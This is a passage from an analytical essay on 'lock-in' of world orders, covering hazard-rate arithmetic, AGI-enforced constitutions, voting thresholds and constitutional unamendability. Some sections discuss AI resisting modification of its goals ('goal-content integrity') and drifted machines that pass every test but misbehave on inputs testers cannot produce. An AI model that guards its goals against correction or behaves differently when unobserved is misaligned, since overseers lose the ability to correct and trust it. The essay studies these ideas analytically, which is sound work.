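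The conditions in the last column can determine whether a case counts as lock-in. The paper allows that most humans might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought about it for long enough. If so, a well-informed observer could have predicted the thoughtful society's values long before anyone held them. There would have been little uncertainty to remove, and therefore no lock-in, even though the values might last as long as any dictator's. Nor would this be persistent path-dependence, which requires that things could easily have gone otherwise. On Ord's definition, however, Case A would still be locked in even if every possible history had led to that charter.

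The definitions also differ on when lock-in happens. Under an ability-based definition, it happens in Case A when enforcement becomes good enough to defeat everyone, and it never happens in Case B. Under the uncertainty-based definition, it might happen in Case B long after the founding, if the first few dozen votes were close and the margins then widened. There may be no exact date. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a group that first makes its society stable in other ways, then reflects for hundreds of years and grows steadily more confident in its values, so the chance that it will move far from them gradually shrinks.

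An order can also persist through luck. Even with a 5% chance of change per century, as in one of the earlier examples, an order has about a 90% chance of lasting two centuries, which would be long enough to meet the Formation Research definition. But it would almost certainly not last ten thousand years, so a forecaster would not have called it locked in when it began. Whether persistence has to be predictable or only has to occur is a separate question from whether an order persists because it cannot change or because it chooses not to.

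Under some definitions, even the most durable orders can fail to count as lock-in if civilisation lasts long enough. If nothing else ended them, the two durable orders in the earlier worked example would last 200 million years on average. *AGI and Lock-in* would count that as lock-in, since it requires only millions of years. Under Forethought's conditions, the answer would depend on how long civilisation lasts. Two hundred million years is a fifth of a billion-year civilisation, which seems a meaningful fraction, but only 0.02% of a trillion-year civilisation that has spread to the stars. The effects of an order might also outlast the order itself, as the example of a dominant America or China shows.

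A lock-in need not involve a world order like those in the three cases. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a scenario in which independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The absence of any authority over the whole would then be locked in. This is permanence by incapacity, since it would hold even if all the colonists came to want a common government.

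### Lost potential and lost expected value

A similar disagreement arises over what makes something an existential catastrophe. Ord describes such a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, and writes that this loss means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". It could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the examples of an environment so ruined that people would have to live as foragers forever, and a global totalitarian regime that humanity might never escape.

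"Potential" seems to refer to ability. The foragers have lost their potential because they could not rebuild civilisation however hard they tried. One could instead measure a catastrophe by how much expected value it destroys. This measure would weight a future that people could have reached, but probably never would, by its small probability, however good that future might have been.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let the best futures have a value of 100, and suppose that the expected value of the future is 60 before anyone founds a world order. A bad charter then takes over, with a value of 10 for as long as it lasts. It has a 0.5% chance of giving way within a million years, and if it does, humanity goes on to a future worth 100. Ignoring the value of the years before the change, the expected value is now:

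0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 100 = 10.45

The result is the same in Case A and Case B, so by this measure both charters are catastrophes with a loss of about 50. If potential means what people could achieve if they tried, Case A's charter has destroyed almost all of it and Case B's has destroyed very little, because its people could still vote their way to a future worth 100, even though they choose not to.

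Something terrible has surely happened in Case B. Billions of people will live badly for millions of years, and their descendants will almost certainly do the same. Ord's inclusion of the desired dystopia suggests that he would agree, so his "potential" must cover more than the conditional kind of ability. But the expected-value measure doesn't show that a persuasive book could put things right in Case B.

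Another problem with expected value, which potential avoids, is that it depends on what one knows and so can fall just because somebody learned something. If astronomers discovered that aliens already occupied most of the galaxies within reach, the estimate of 60 might drop to 30. This would be very bad news, but it would be odd to call the discovery itself a catastrophe, since the aliens were there all along. Using the hyper-informed observer's estimate would help, because she would already have known about the aliens.

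As with ability, we need to ask whose potential is meant. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. On these figures, the chance that the region would stay empty is about one in four (0.5 × 0.5). If one also assumed that the replacements would be as good as we are, human extinction would destroy all of humanity's own potential but reduce the region's expected value by only about a quarter, so preventing it would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appeared. MacAskill offers the assumption of equal value only as something a sceptic might accept, but for anyone who did accept it, Ord's account and an expected-value account would disagree about the size of the loss.

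### The odds and the reason

The definitions of lock-in seem to serve different purposes. To predict how the future will go, we need to know how probable change is, but to work out what could still be done about it, and by whom, we need to know why change is improbable. One word can't convey both, so it would be better to report them separately. "Lock-in" could keep its broad sense as long as whoever uses it also names the source of the stability.

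The formula for deliberate change already helps make this distinction, because it separates attempts from successes. Reports on the two orders in the worked example would give the same odds of change but different reasons for them. In the order resembling Case A, people would often try to change it, but enforcement would defeat them. In the one resembling Case B, people could succeed but do not want to. Finnveden and his co-authors already make a similar distinction when they describe an institution as stable in the face of some things but not others, such as the decisions of certain people.

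These two facts still fail to separate a rash founder who rules in person from the thoughtful society. Both could change their order easily, and neither is likely to try. The difference lies in how they would respond to a good reason for changing. That can be put as another product:

chance of change for a good reason = chance that a decisive objection comes up × chance that those in power act on it

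For the thoughtful society, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody finds a decisive objection nobody has considered, and a 0.9 chance that the society would act on it. For the founder, who decided in a hurry, there might be a 0.9 chance per century that somebody points out a decisive objection, and a one-in-a-million chance that she listens. The chance of change is 0.0000009 per century in both cases, but the society is unlikely to change because it is probably right, and the founder because she will not listen. An outsider would find these figures very hard to estimate, especially as the founder might sincerely believe she has thought about everything. Past behaviour gives some evidence, since a society that has changed its mind on other matters when the arguments were good is more likely to be open than one that has never changed its mind about anything.

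A fuller report is harder to produce than a single verdict, and people who are trying to warn the public will prefer one word, as the founder of Formation Research does. The report's account of why an order is stable can also go out of date while the probability of change stays the same. An order might begin by crushing its opponents, then keep its charter for a thousand years after the last of them died, with the machines still on guard and nobody left who wished to test them. By then it would last because people were content with it, and a historian who relied on a description from the founding would wrongly attribute its survival to enforcement.

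## How could each kind last for a very long time?

Whatever keeps an order in place, its hazard rate has to be tiny if it is to last. An order with a constant hazard rate has an even chance of surviving a million years only if

annual hazard rate = 0.693 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Orders with this hazard rate would last about 1.4 million years on average.

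The figure is easier to judge when the people can review their order. Suppose that in Case B they hold a free vote on the charter every 25 years. For the charter to have an even chance of surviving all 40,000 votes in a million years, the chance of repeal at each vote could be no more than about 1 in 58,000. If that chance were 1%, the charter would have an even chance of lasting about 1,700 years, and if it were 0.1%, about 17,000 years.

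### Forty thousand free votes

In a large electorate, chance alone would almost never cause a repeal. Suppose a billion citizens vote independently, each with a 51% chance of voting to keep the charter. The expected majority for keeping it is 20 million votes, and chance would typically shift this by only about 30,000. The greater risk is a change in opinion across the electorate that lowers the 51% to 49%. A scandal, a famine or a popular preacher could do this within a generation.

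If each generation decided afresh whether to keep it, the charter would face possible repeal 40,000 times in a million years. For the charter to have an even chance of lasting that long, the chance of repeal could be no higher than about 1 in 58,000 each time. Nothing in political history suggests that free people are so predictable, so independent votes are very unlikely to produce a million-year order.

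A charter put to repeated votes might last for a very long time if the votes depend on a common cause. Suppose that, when the charter begins, the arguments for it are equally likely to be very strong or somewhat weaker. The chance of repeal at each vote is one in a million if they are very strong and one in a thousand if they are weaker, so the chance of repeal at the first vote is about 1 in 2,000. The charter has about a 48% chance of surviving a million years, because it would almost certainly survive with very strong arguments and almost certainly be repealed with weaker ones. If every vote carried an independent 1-in-2,000 risk, its chance would be only about one in 500 million. The chances differ because the main uncertainty is about the quality of the arguments, which is the same at every vote.

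Past votes would also be evidence about future ones. After 4,000 votes over 100,000 years, an observer could be about 98% sure that the arguments were strong.

A world order that lasts because people keep choosing it needs something that carries over from one generation to the next, such as the same wants or incentives. But people who all think alike may all be persuaded by the same new objection, so the order could survive thousands of votes and then fall to a single argument that nobody had thought of before.

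### Storing a constitution

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed account of how Case A's AGI-enforced constitution could last. The founders would have to preserve their values, keep the enforcing machines loyal to those values, and stop anyone else from overthrowing the machines.

Writing preserves words but little of the judgement behind them. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create. Founders with AGI could store whole minds, which could answer questions that the founders never foresaw. A stored mind might be an emulation of a founder's brain, meaning a computer copy detailed enough to think as the original did, or an AGI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

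Computers store such a mind as a long string of yes-or-no marks, and caretakers can correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose each mark in each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a century, independently of the other copies. If there are three copies, the caretakers accept whatever at least two of them agree on. The majority is wrong only if two or three copies have failed:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

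If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that most of them fail is about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. If the caretakers repair damaged copies every century, errors will not accumulate.

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority goes wrong in a century | Chance that the mark is wrong after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
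| 3 | 0.03% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

After a million years, a mark kept in three copies is as likely to be wrong as right, no better than a mark kept in one. But each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of nearly thirty. With nineteen copies, a charter of a million marks would have about a one in 100,000 chance of containing any error after a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that ordinary hardware is already extremely reliable and that some codes are more efficient than plain repetition. The same method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common result is used in the next. The amount of hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

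This depends on the copies failing independently. If a meteor hits a building that contains all nineteen, the majority rule is useless. The founders would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Worldwide disasters are rare, but over a million years one could well end a world order. The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. An order that faced the same risk every century would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies it kept. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that machines would face a much lower risk, because they would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic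 eruption.

### Consulting the original

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs accurately, but programs that run accurately can still change the machine. A machine that governs has to keep learning. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning might alter them.

The founders could guard against drift by keeping the original AGI unchanged and starting a fresh copy for each hard case. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A fresh copy would have had no time to drift, but it would know nothing about the present, and whoever briefed it could influence its decision. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests starting many copies and giving them the evidence in different orders. Some could advise on how to brief the others, and the copies could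 then discuss the case and vote. Working machines would return to a tested state as often as their jobs allowed. Supervisors with less exposure to the outside world would check the machines that needed long experience to do their jobs.

Voting among the copies would correct random drift. But copies of the same mind are likely to find the same arguments persuasive, so an argument that converts one might convert them all. According to the paper, a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to engage with such arguments. It could settle for a safe but imperfect decision whenever a dilemma caused trouble, or even stop all progress in philosophy or technology. This would protect the constitution, but it would also shut out arguments that might reveal the founders' mistakes. If the institution stopped technological progress too early, it might never be able to leave Earth, which will become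 uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

The authors think institutions that keep studying philosophy might eventually converge on much the same behaviour, whatever values they started with. If so, only an institution that refused to pursue some questions could keep its founders' distinctive values indefinitely.

Tests might also fail to detect a machine that had drifted. It might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it received something the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The authors suggest supervising machines that receive unprecedented inputs and inspecting their internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that inspectors could understand in detail.

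In his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Robin Hanson raised a broader doubt about stable values. He noted that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is immortal but "consistently rots". These are good objections to the idea that immortality is enough to keep values stable, but they are weaker against an institution that could compare its current managers with its founders in their original condition, which no firm or nation has ever been able to do. Software also rots largely because the systems around it change, and an order that controlled the whole world could keep those systems from changing.

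Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about building loyal machines and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about orders that last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most of what might change its values.

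### Stopping rivals

This argument assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers or police joined a revolt or refused to put it down. If loyal machines replaced soldiers and police, and also produced the institution's energy and goods, neither a mutiny nor a general strike could bring it down. Opponents would have to attack the institution, and it could watch for signs of an attack.

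It could even assign one AGI to watch each person constantly. According to the paper, renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That would have been unaffordable for a whole population, so the argument relies on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer. A hundredfold fall in price would bring the cost down to $880 a year. The paper says that computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between about 6 and 300 per decade, though it notes that current hardware is approaching physical limits.

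The authors doubt that an institution would need so much surveillance. It might only need to control very destructive weapons, unauthorised departures into space and perhaps a few dangerous ideas or technologies. Their main worry is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world but not in a more divided one. If all the loyal machines shared a software flaw, having more of them would not help, as with the meteor in the storage example.

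It is uncertain whether any institution would become so dominant. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky treats lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in human history. He lists death and the turnover of generations, limited control over what people do, natural events, and governments' wish to improve things among the reasons societies have kept changing. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these, but he is less sure about competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside.

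Karnofsky gives some reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever developed advanced AI a few months before everyone else might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might agree to divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He is "far from confident" about any of this.

Continued competition might make some features of the world permanent without a world government. In his review, Hanson accuses MacAskill of mixing up two processes under the name "value lock-in". In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents anyone from departing from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable universe gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Karnofsky describes a similar outcome in which military competition might fill most of the galaxy with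 beings that do little except strive for resources.

The two processes Hanson distinguishes restrict people in different ways. After a takeover, an enforcer defeats anyone who tries to change the order. Under competition, any group can give up the prevailing values, but it will then lose ground to groups that keep them, so no group can change the world on its own. The competitive case is closer to Ord's undesired dystopia, in which people might escape if they could coordinate, than to Case A.

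MacAskill favours institutions that limit competition so that humanity has time to reflect on its values. Hanson thinks a central power able to do this might itself freeze values, and would probably do so sooner than competition would. He also doubts that a single AI could suddenly outstrip everyone else. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that an order could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, which does not require one AI to outstrip the rest. Hanson's doubt is about how likely a dominant power is to arise, so it does not address the paper's claim about how long one could last.

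### Distance and outsiders

An order that spread into space would be harder to destroy, but its people might lose the ability to make decisions together. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a proposal from one edge would take at least 100,000 years to reach the other, and the replies would take just as long to return. A million years would allow at most five such consultations. Even if the galaxy's charter permitted amendments and most colonists wanted one, they could hardly debate and adopt it together.

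Enforcing a constitution from a distant capital would be slow, so each expedition would need its own copy and its own enforcers. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if each expedition had stable values, all of them could stay true to the original constitution without communicating. They could also agree in advance on how to resolve any differences if they met again.

Without those enforcers, distance could have the opposite effect. Forethought discusses the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first acquired a system could then hold it indefinitely, and the initial division of the stars would shape the distribution of power from then on, even if owners later traded some systems. But a colony that abandoned the common constitution would be as safe from attack as one that kept it, so the rules within each territory could change even if the division of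 territory lasted.

Aliens are the main exception to the claim that a dominant institution could defeat any rival, since they might already be more powerful when the two first met. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and he concludes that "forever" is not at issue. This is a serious objection to an order lasting a trillion years, but not to one lasting a million. Finnveden and his co-authors also think contact is probably billions of years away, and they regard aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise locked-in order. Aside from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

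### Why a ruler would keep the same goals

In Case C, the ruler could change the order at any time, so it lasts only if the ruler's wishes stay the same. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how good they are, and that almost all of them would try to prevent anyone from modifying it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to keep them.

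Suppose a ruler's main aim is for everyone to speak one language, and someone offers him a pill that would make him love linguistic variety instead. After taking it, he would be delighted to see hundreds of languages flourish. But he has to decide beforehand, when he would consider that future a failure. So he refuses the pill, though nothing prevents him from taking it. If he gets the same offer every 25 years, he will refuse each time for the same reason. Over a million years he would make 40,000 such decisions, and an order based on choice can last that long only if those decisions are not independent.

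Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will often change its other goals as it learns more about how to get what it ultimately wants. Charters are mostly means to an end, so a people who wanted above all to live in peace might keep that aim but rewrite their charter many times as they found better ways to prevent wars. Goal preservation would make the charter itself permanent only if they valued it for its own sake or always believed it was the best available means.

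Bostrom also describes several situations in which an agent might change its final goals. It might do so to win others' trust, for instance by adopting the goal of keeping its promises and letting them verify this. It might respond to other people's preferences about its goals. It might want to become a different sort of agent, such as one motivated by compassion. Or it might discard a part of its goals that took a lot of resources to store and was unlikely ever to matter. Some of these reasons would be weaker for the ruler of a singleton, which would have no outside powers whose trust it needed. But a wish to become more compassionate could change the order even after thousands of years.

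The goal-preservation argument fits people less well than machines. Bostrom notes that we often let our values drift, perhaps because we do not know exactly what they are. Someone may decide to have a child, for example, expecting to care about it later in a way they do not now. An electorate also has no single set of goals, so the argument applies better to the ruler in Case C than to the voters in Case B. It could fit people better if they learned to edit their own minds. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty in his faith, and someone who chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey him. A population that did this, or that designed its children to hold the same views, could be far more predictable than any electorate so far.

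Opinions might also become stable without anyone trying to make them so. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that technological, economic and demographic changes are a major cause of changes in values and institutions. If those changes slow down after a burst of rapid growth and expansion into space, values and institutions will probably change more slowly too. This is plausible, but a slowdown may not be enough. An order that now faced a 1% chance of repeal every 25 years would need that risk to fall by a factor of almost 600 to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

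### When people fear the next step

Some orders could last even though the people who could change them would prefer something else. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) presents a mathematical model of societies whose members look ahead when they decide whether to change their institutions. In the model, an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives preferred by enough people to bring about a change are unstable. People may also resist a more efficient arrangement because they fear the further changes that would follow.

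An invented example shows how this works. A council of the founders' heirs governs the world under a strict charter. The heirs would prefer a moderate charter that gave ordinary citizens some of the votes, and so would the citizens. But the citizens would then have enough votes to pass an open charter, which would remove the heirs from power. Per generation, the heirs value life under the strict charter at 5, the moderate one at 8 and the open one at 1. They expect the moderate charter to last one generation and the open one to last indefinitely. Over ten generations, the two choices are worth:

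keep the strict charter: 10 × 5 = 50

adopt the moderate charter: 8 + 9 × 1 = 17

The heirs therefore keep the strict charter, though everyone would rather live under the moderate one. Each later council faces the same choice for the same reasons, so the councils' decisions are far from independent. If the heirs cared only about their own generation, they would choose the moderate charter, which gives them 8 instead of 5. This kind of stability therefore needs rulers who foresee and care about what happens later. It also depends on the starting point. If the world had begun under the open charter, it would have stayed there, because the citizens would have had no reason to leave it.

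The order in this example is permanent because the heirs choose to keep it. They could adopt the moderate charter, but they could not make it last. If machines could reliably enforce that charter and block any move to the open one, the heirs would reform at once. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values might use AI in roughly this way, by jointly designing systems that enforce a compromise. The technology that could make an order impossible to change would then also remove one reason people choose not to change their current order.

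### Lock-in escape velocity

An order could last a million years even if its founders can secure it for only a short time at first. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders use a short period of secure power to secure a longer one. For example, leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, and then use those 20 to secure another 40.

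If the first period is a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. An order with a 96% chance of surviving each period has about an even chance of surviving all 17, since 0.96^17 is about 0.5. A 96% chance of surviving a decade is not unusual for a government, but keeping the same odds as the periods lengthened would be extraordinary. The annual hazard rate would have to fall from about 0.4% in the first decade to about 0.000006% in the last period, which would be more than 600,000 years long.

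There are reasons to expect at least some of this fall in cost. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could spread the cost over time and learn to build more stable AGI as it went. Its leaders might at first want some stability just to protect themselves, because AGI could cause so much change in a single year that ordinary people would live through many upheavals. Once they had paid for surveillance or central enforcement of treaties, extending the order's life might cost little more.

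But the doubling could stop. An institution might nearly eliminate the risk of rebellion and still face risks from disasters or flaws in its own design that it could not reduce any further. The calculation assumes that in each period the institution gains the means to secure another period twice as long, and nobody has observed an institution doing this even a few times in a row.

The same process might protect societies that have not made up their minds. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could extend into longer ones. A society that had secured 10 years of open debate could use them to secure another 20, preserving the conditions for changing its mind.

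### Would the two kinds converge?

Over a million years, an order that people were free to change might well become one they could not change. Karnofsky points out that societies opposed to lock-in keep getting chances to change their minds, while even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could lock a society in indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually.

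Case B faces this risk at every vote, because the people could amend the charter to abolish their power to amend it. They might do so because they like the charter so much that they want to protect it from their descendants. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of this at each vote, the power to amend would have only about a 2% chance of surviving 40,000 votes. The charter might last a million years, but by then it would almost certainly have become a Case A charter.

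The two kinds of permanence are also closely connected in that the people in Case A cannot change the constitution because the machines will not stop enforcing it. The machines could stop if they wanted to, but they continue because enforcing the constitution is their own goal, and goal preservation keeps them from giving it up. If the machines count as agents with a choice, Case A has much the same structure as Case C, with the machines in place of the ruler.

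The two kinds would still differ for the people who live under them. In Case B, a new argument against the charter could end the order at the next vote if it persuaded enough people. In Case A, the argument would have to persuade the machines, which the founders would have designed to ignore it. Case A would also be safest if nothing new ever happened, while the people in Case B could keep learning as long as they still found the charter worth keeping.

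For the same reason, keeping Case B open might require some of Case A's machinery. Finnveden and his co-authors say an institution could probably prevent revolutions while still letting its population change the system by voting. They also think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The machines would then protect voting rather than the charter, and would have to refuse an order to end voting even if a majority gave it. They would also have to resist drift as reliably as the enforcers in Case A, since they would decide what counted as a fair vote.

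## Does an amendment procedure keep a world order open to change?

If machines protected voting and nothing else, the order would be conditionally stable, meaning it could change only through a few channels its founders endorse. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that founders who were very unsure what they wanted could use the same design to protect good conditions for debate, so that only the results of the debate could change the order.

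The founders would have to decide what happens when the channels conflict. Voters might ban further moral inquiry, or inquirers might conclude after centuries that something the voters insist on is wrong. The enforcers would need to know which channel takes priority, and the founders' ranking would be as hard to change as anything in Case A.

A world order's endorsed channels for change also have to work in practice. A charter's amendment article may set conditions that nobody will ever meet, in which case it only appears to provide such a channel.

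### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose a world assembly has 100 voters and 60 of them want to change the charter. If an amendment needs 51 votes, the change passes. If it needs 67, the change fails, and it will keep failing unless at least seven more voters support it.

Under the earlier formula, a majority's bid for change counts as a serious attempt. With the 67-vote rule, the 60 voters who want change can attempt it at any time but will always fail, so their order behaves like Case A. If only 20 voters wanted the change, the same rule would hardly matter, because the other 80 would be content, and the order would behave like Case B. So the rule alone doesn't show which kind of permanence an order has. If support varied between 30 and 60 votes over thousands of years, the change would eventually pass under the 51-vote rule but never under the 67-vote rule.

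A people who could abolish voting with 51 votes might do so in one bad year. A 67-vote threshold makes that much less likely, but it protects the charter's mistakes equally well.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) examines which voting rules a society would keep if it could vote on the rules themselves. It models a constitution as a pair of numbers, where *s* is the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and *S* is the number needed to change *s*.

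(*s*, *S*) is self-stable if, for every other rule *s′*, fewer than *S* voters prefer *s′* to *s*

Voters in the model do not yet know which side they will take on a future question, only how likely they are to favour change, and each wants to be on the winning side. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, everyone prefers majority rule, even in a very conservative society, because however a vote splits, each person is more likely to be in the larger group.

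Majority rule with a two-thirds rule for amendments is a common arrangement, but it may not survive when voters differ in how often they favour change. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples there are 16 voters. Five almost never favour change (a 1% chance on any question) and eleven almost always do (99%). The eleven would like a threshold of only six votes, because if exactly six people favour a change, nearly all of them come from the eleven, and each of the eleven has a better than even chance (about 6 in 11) of being among them. Majority rule requires nine votes and an amendment requires eleven, so the eleven have just enough votes to lower the threshold to six.

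If amendments needed all 16 votes, the five could block the change and the constitution would be self-stable. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business, with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable in every society their model allows. Apart from a slightly weaker version for odd numbers of voters, no other fixed pair of voting thresholds has this property. Whether any other constitution is self-stable depends on who the voters are, and they expect such constitutions to last only while a society's views have some continuity.

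In the model, the surest way to make a constitution outlast every shift in opinion is to give each voter a veto. A constitution counts as self-stable if everybody likes it, but also if eleven people out of sixteen want to change it and can't. The model is simple, with a fixed set of voters, equal votes and one yes-or-no question. It deals only with how many votes a decision should need, so it can't show whether people would keep the rest of a charter.

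An amendment procedure can also be too loose. When the same threshold governs ordinary votes and changes to itself, some societies have no stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe a society of five voters in which enough voters want to lower the threshold to two whenever it is three, and enough want to raise it to three whenever it is two.

A high voting threshold is weaker than it looks if a smaller majority can lower it. In California, school bonds needed a two-thirds vote until 2000, when voters lowered the requirement to 55% through a ballot proposition that needed only a simple majority. The proposition won 53.4% of the vote, too little to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

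### Amendable on paper

The United States has a written procedure for amending its Constitution but now has little practical chance of using it. Under Article V, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and Congress must call a convention to propose amendments if two-thirds of the state legislatures ask for one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify the proposal, so any 13 can block it. The 13 least populous states had about 4% of the fifty states' population at the 2020 census.

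*Is the Constitution of Canada the World's Most Difficult to Amend?* (Richard Albert, 2015) reports that members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 proposals to amend the US Constitution since 1789. Congress sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27, according to *Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary from the US Government Publishing Office. The most recent ratification was in 1992. Only six proposals failed at the ratification stage, so nearly all the other unsuccessful ones died in Congress. The power of 13 states to refuse may still have mattered, since Congress has little reason to send out an amendment that it expects to fail. The 11,000 proposals were also not all serious attempts in the sense used earlier, because introducing one takes a member of Congress little effort.

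Albert (2014), in *Constructive Unamendability in Canada and the United States*, calls a provision "constructively" unamendable when its text allows amendment but politics makes the necessary agreement practically unimaginable. His main American example is the equal representation of the states in the Senate. Article V lets a state give up its equal vote by consent, but Albert thinks no state would ever consent.

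Albert's other example is Canada's Senate. Until 1982, reforming it required the consent of the British Parliament. Canada then acquired its own amendment rules, but he judges that reform became no easier. National agreements in 1987 and 1992 both failed. The government later tried to change how senators are selected through a simpler procedure that needed only the federal Parliament, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was the wrong procedure. Canadians had gained a legal power that they could not use, partly because deep divisions from the negotiations over the new rules carried over into later negotiations.

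By Lawford-Smith's rule, amending the US Senate clause is feasible for the states acting together but infeasible for any reformer, who has to take the small states' refusal as given. The clause is permanent because the group chooses to keep it, but members who want to change it are nearly unable to do so, much as a lone dissenter is in Case B.

Stalemates can end, however. In *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution*, Albert describes the condition as temporary and expects amendment to become possible again eventually. This is likely over the long periods that matter for a world order. Even if a stalemate had only a 1% chance of ending in any century, it would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a hundred thousand years. An order could depend on a stalemate for that long only if something kept people's disagreements the same.

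An amendment procedure can also become less effective while its text stays the same. Codrington (2025), in *Springboard to Article V*, argues that the US Constitution, which is notoriously hard to amend, is failing to maintain a fair electoral system. Amendments have to pass through elected legislatures, so if elections deteriorate, the procedure for repairing them deteriorates too.

### Rules declared unamendable

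Some constitutions rule out certain amendments altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity and the federal system from amendment. Albert's 2014 paper lists many such clauses, which protect very different things. Turkey and Togo protect secularism, Iran theocracy, Jordan and Kuwait monarchy, and France and Italy the republic. Some protections expire. Article V of the U.S. Constitution shielded the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and Cape Verde's constitution allowed no amendments for its first five years.

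An unamendable clause makes certain changes legally invalid, but that doesn't make them fail. Albert notes that such clauses do not survive a revolution, and that they may even provoke one by leaving opponents no lawful route. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun, he explains that the philosopher John Locke wrote a constitution for Carolina in 1669 that was supposed to last forever without amendment, but did not last. In Case A, the machines would defeat any change the charter declared invalid. Article 79(3) legally limits what German institutions may do, whereas the same words in a machine-enforced world charter would limit what anybody could do.

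Reformers can also get around such clauses in a way that looks lawful. Suppose Article 10 protects a state's seats and Article 20 forbids amending Article 10. Reformers first repeal Article 20 by the ordinary procedure, then amend Article 10, which is now unprotected. Albert considers this "double amendment" as a way around equal representation in the US Senate and calls it strictly legal but illegitimate. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004), in the journal *Ratio Juris*, discusses a 1995 paper that defends the method outright.

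Drafters can block a double amendment, which repeals the clause protecting a rule and then changes the rule, by writing a clause that also protects itself. The philosopher Peter Suber gives a model in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, a chapter of his book on the subject: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." If the drafters of a world order forgot to include "nor this sentence", machines that followed the letter of the charter would accept a double amendment, while machines that followed its purpose would reject it and would therefore be judging what the founders had meant.

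### A clause that amends itself

Amending the amendment procedure raises a logical puzzle, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross set out in 1969. Suppose a clause in a charter makes an amendment valid only if three-quarters of the regions approve it. The regions use this clause to adopt a new one in its place that requires only two-thirds. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, but the two are incompatible, since under the old clause two-thirds is never enough. If we treat legal authority as a chain of deductions, the conclusion contradicts its own premise.

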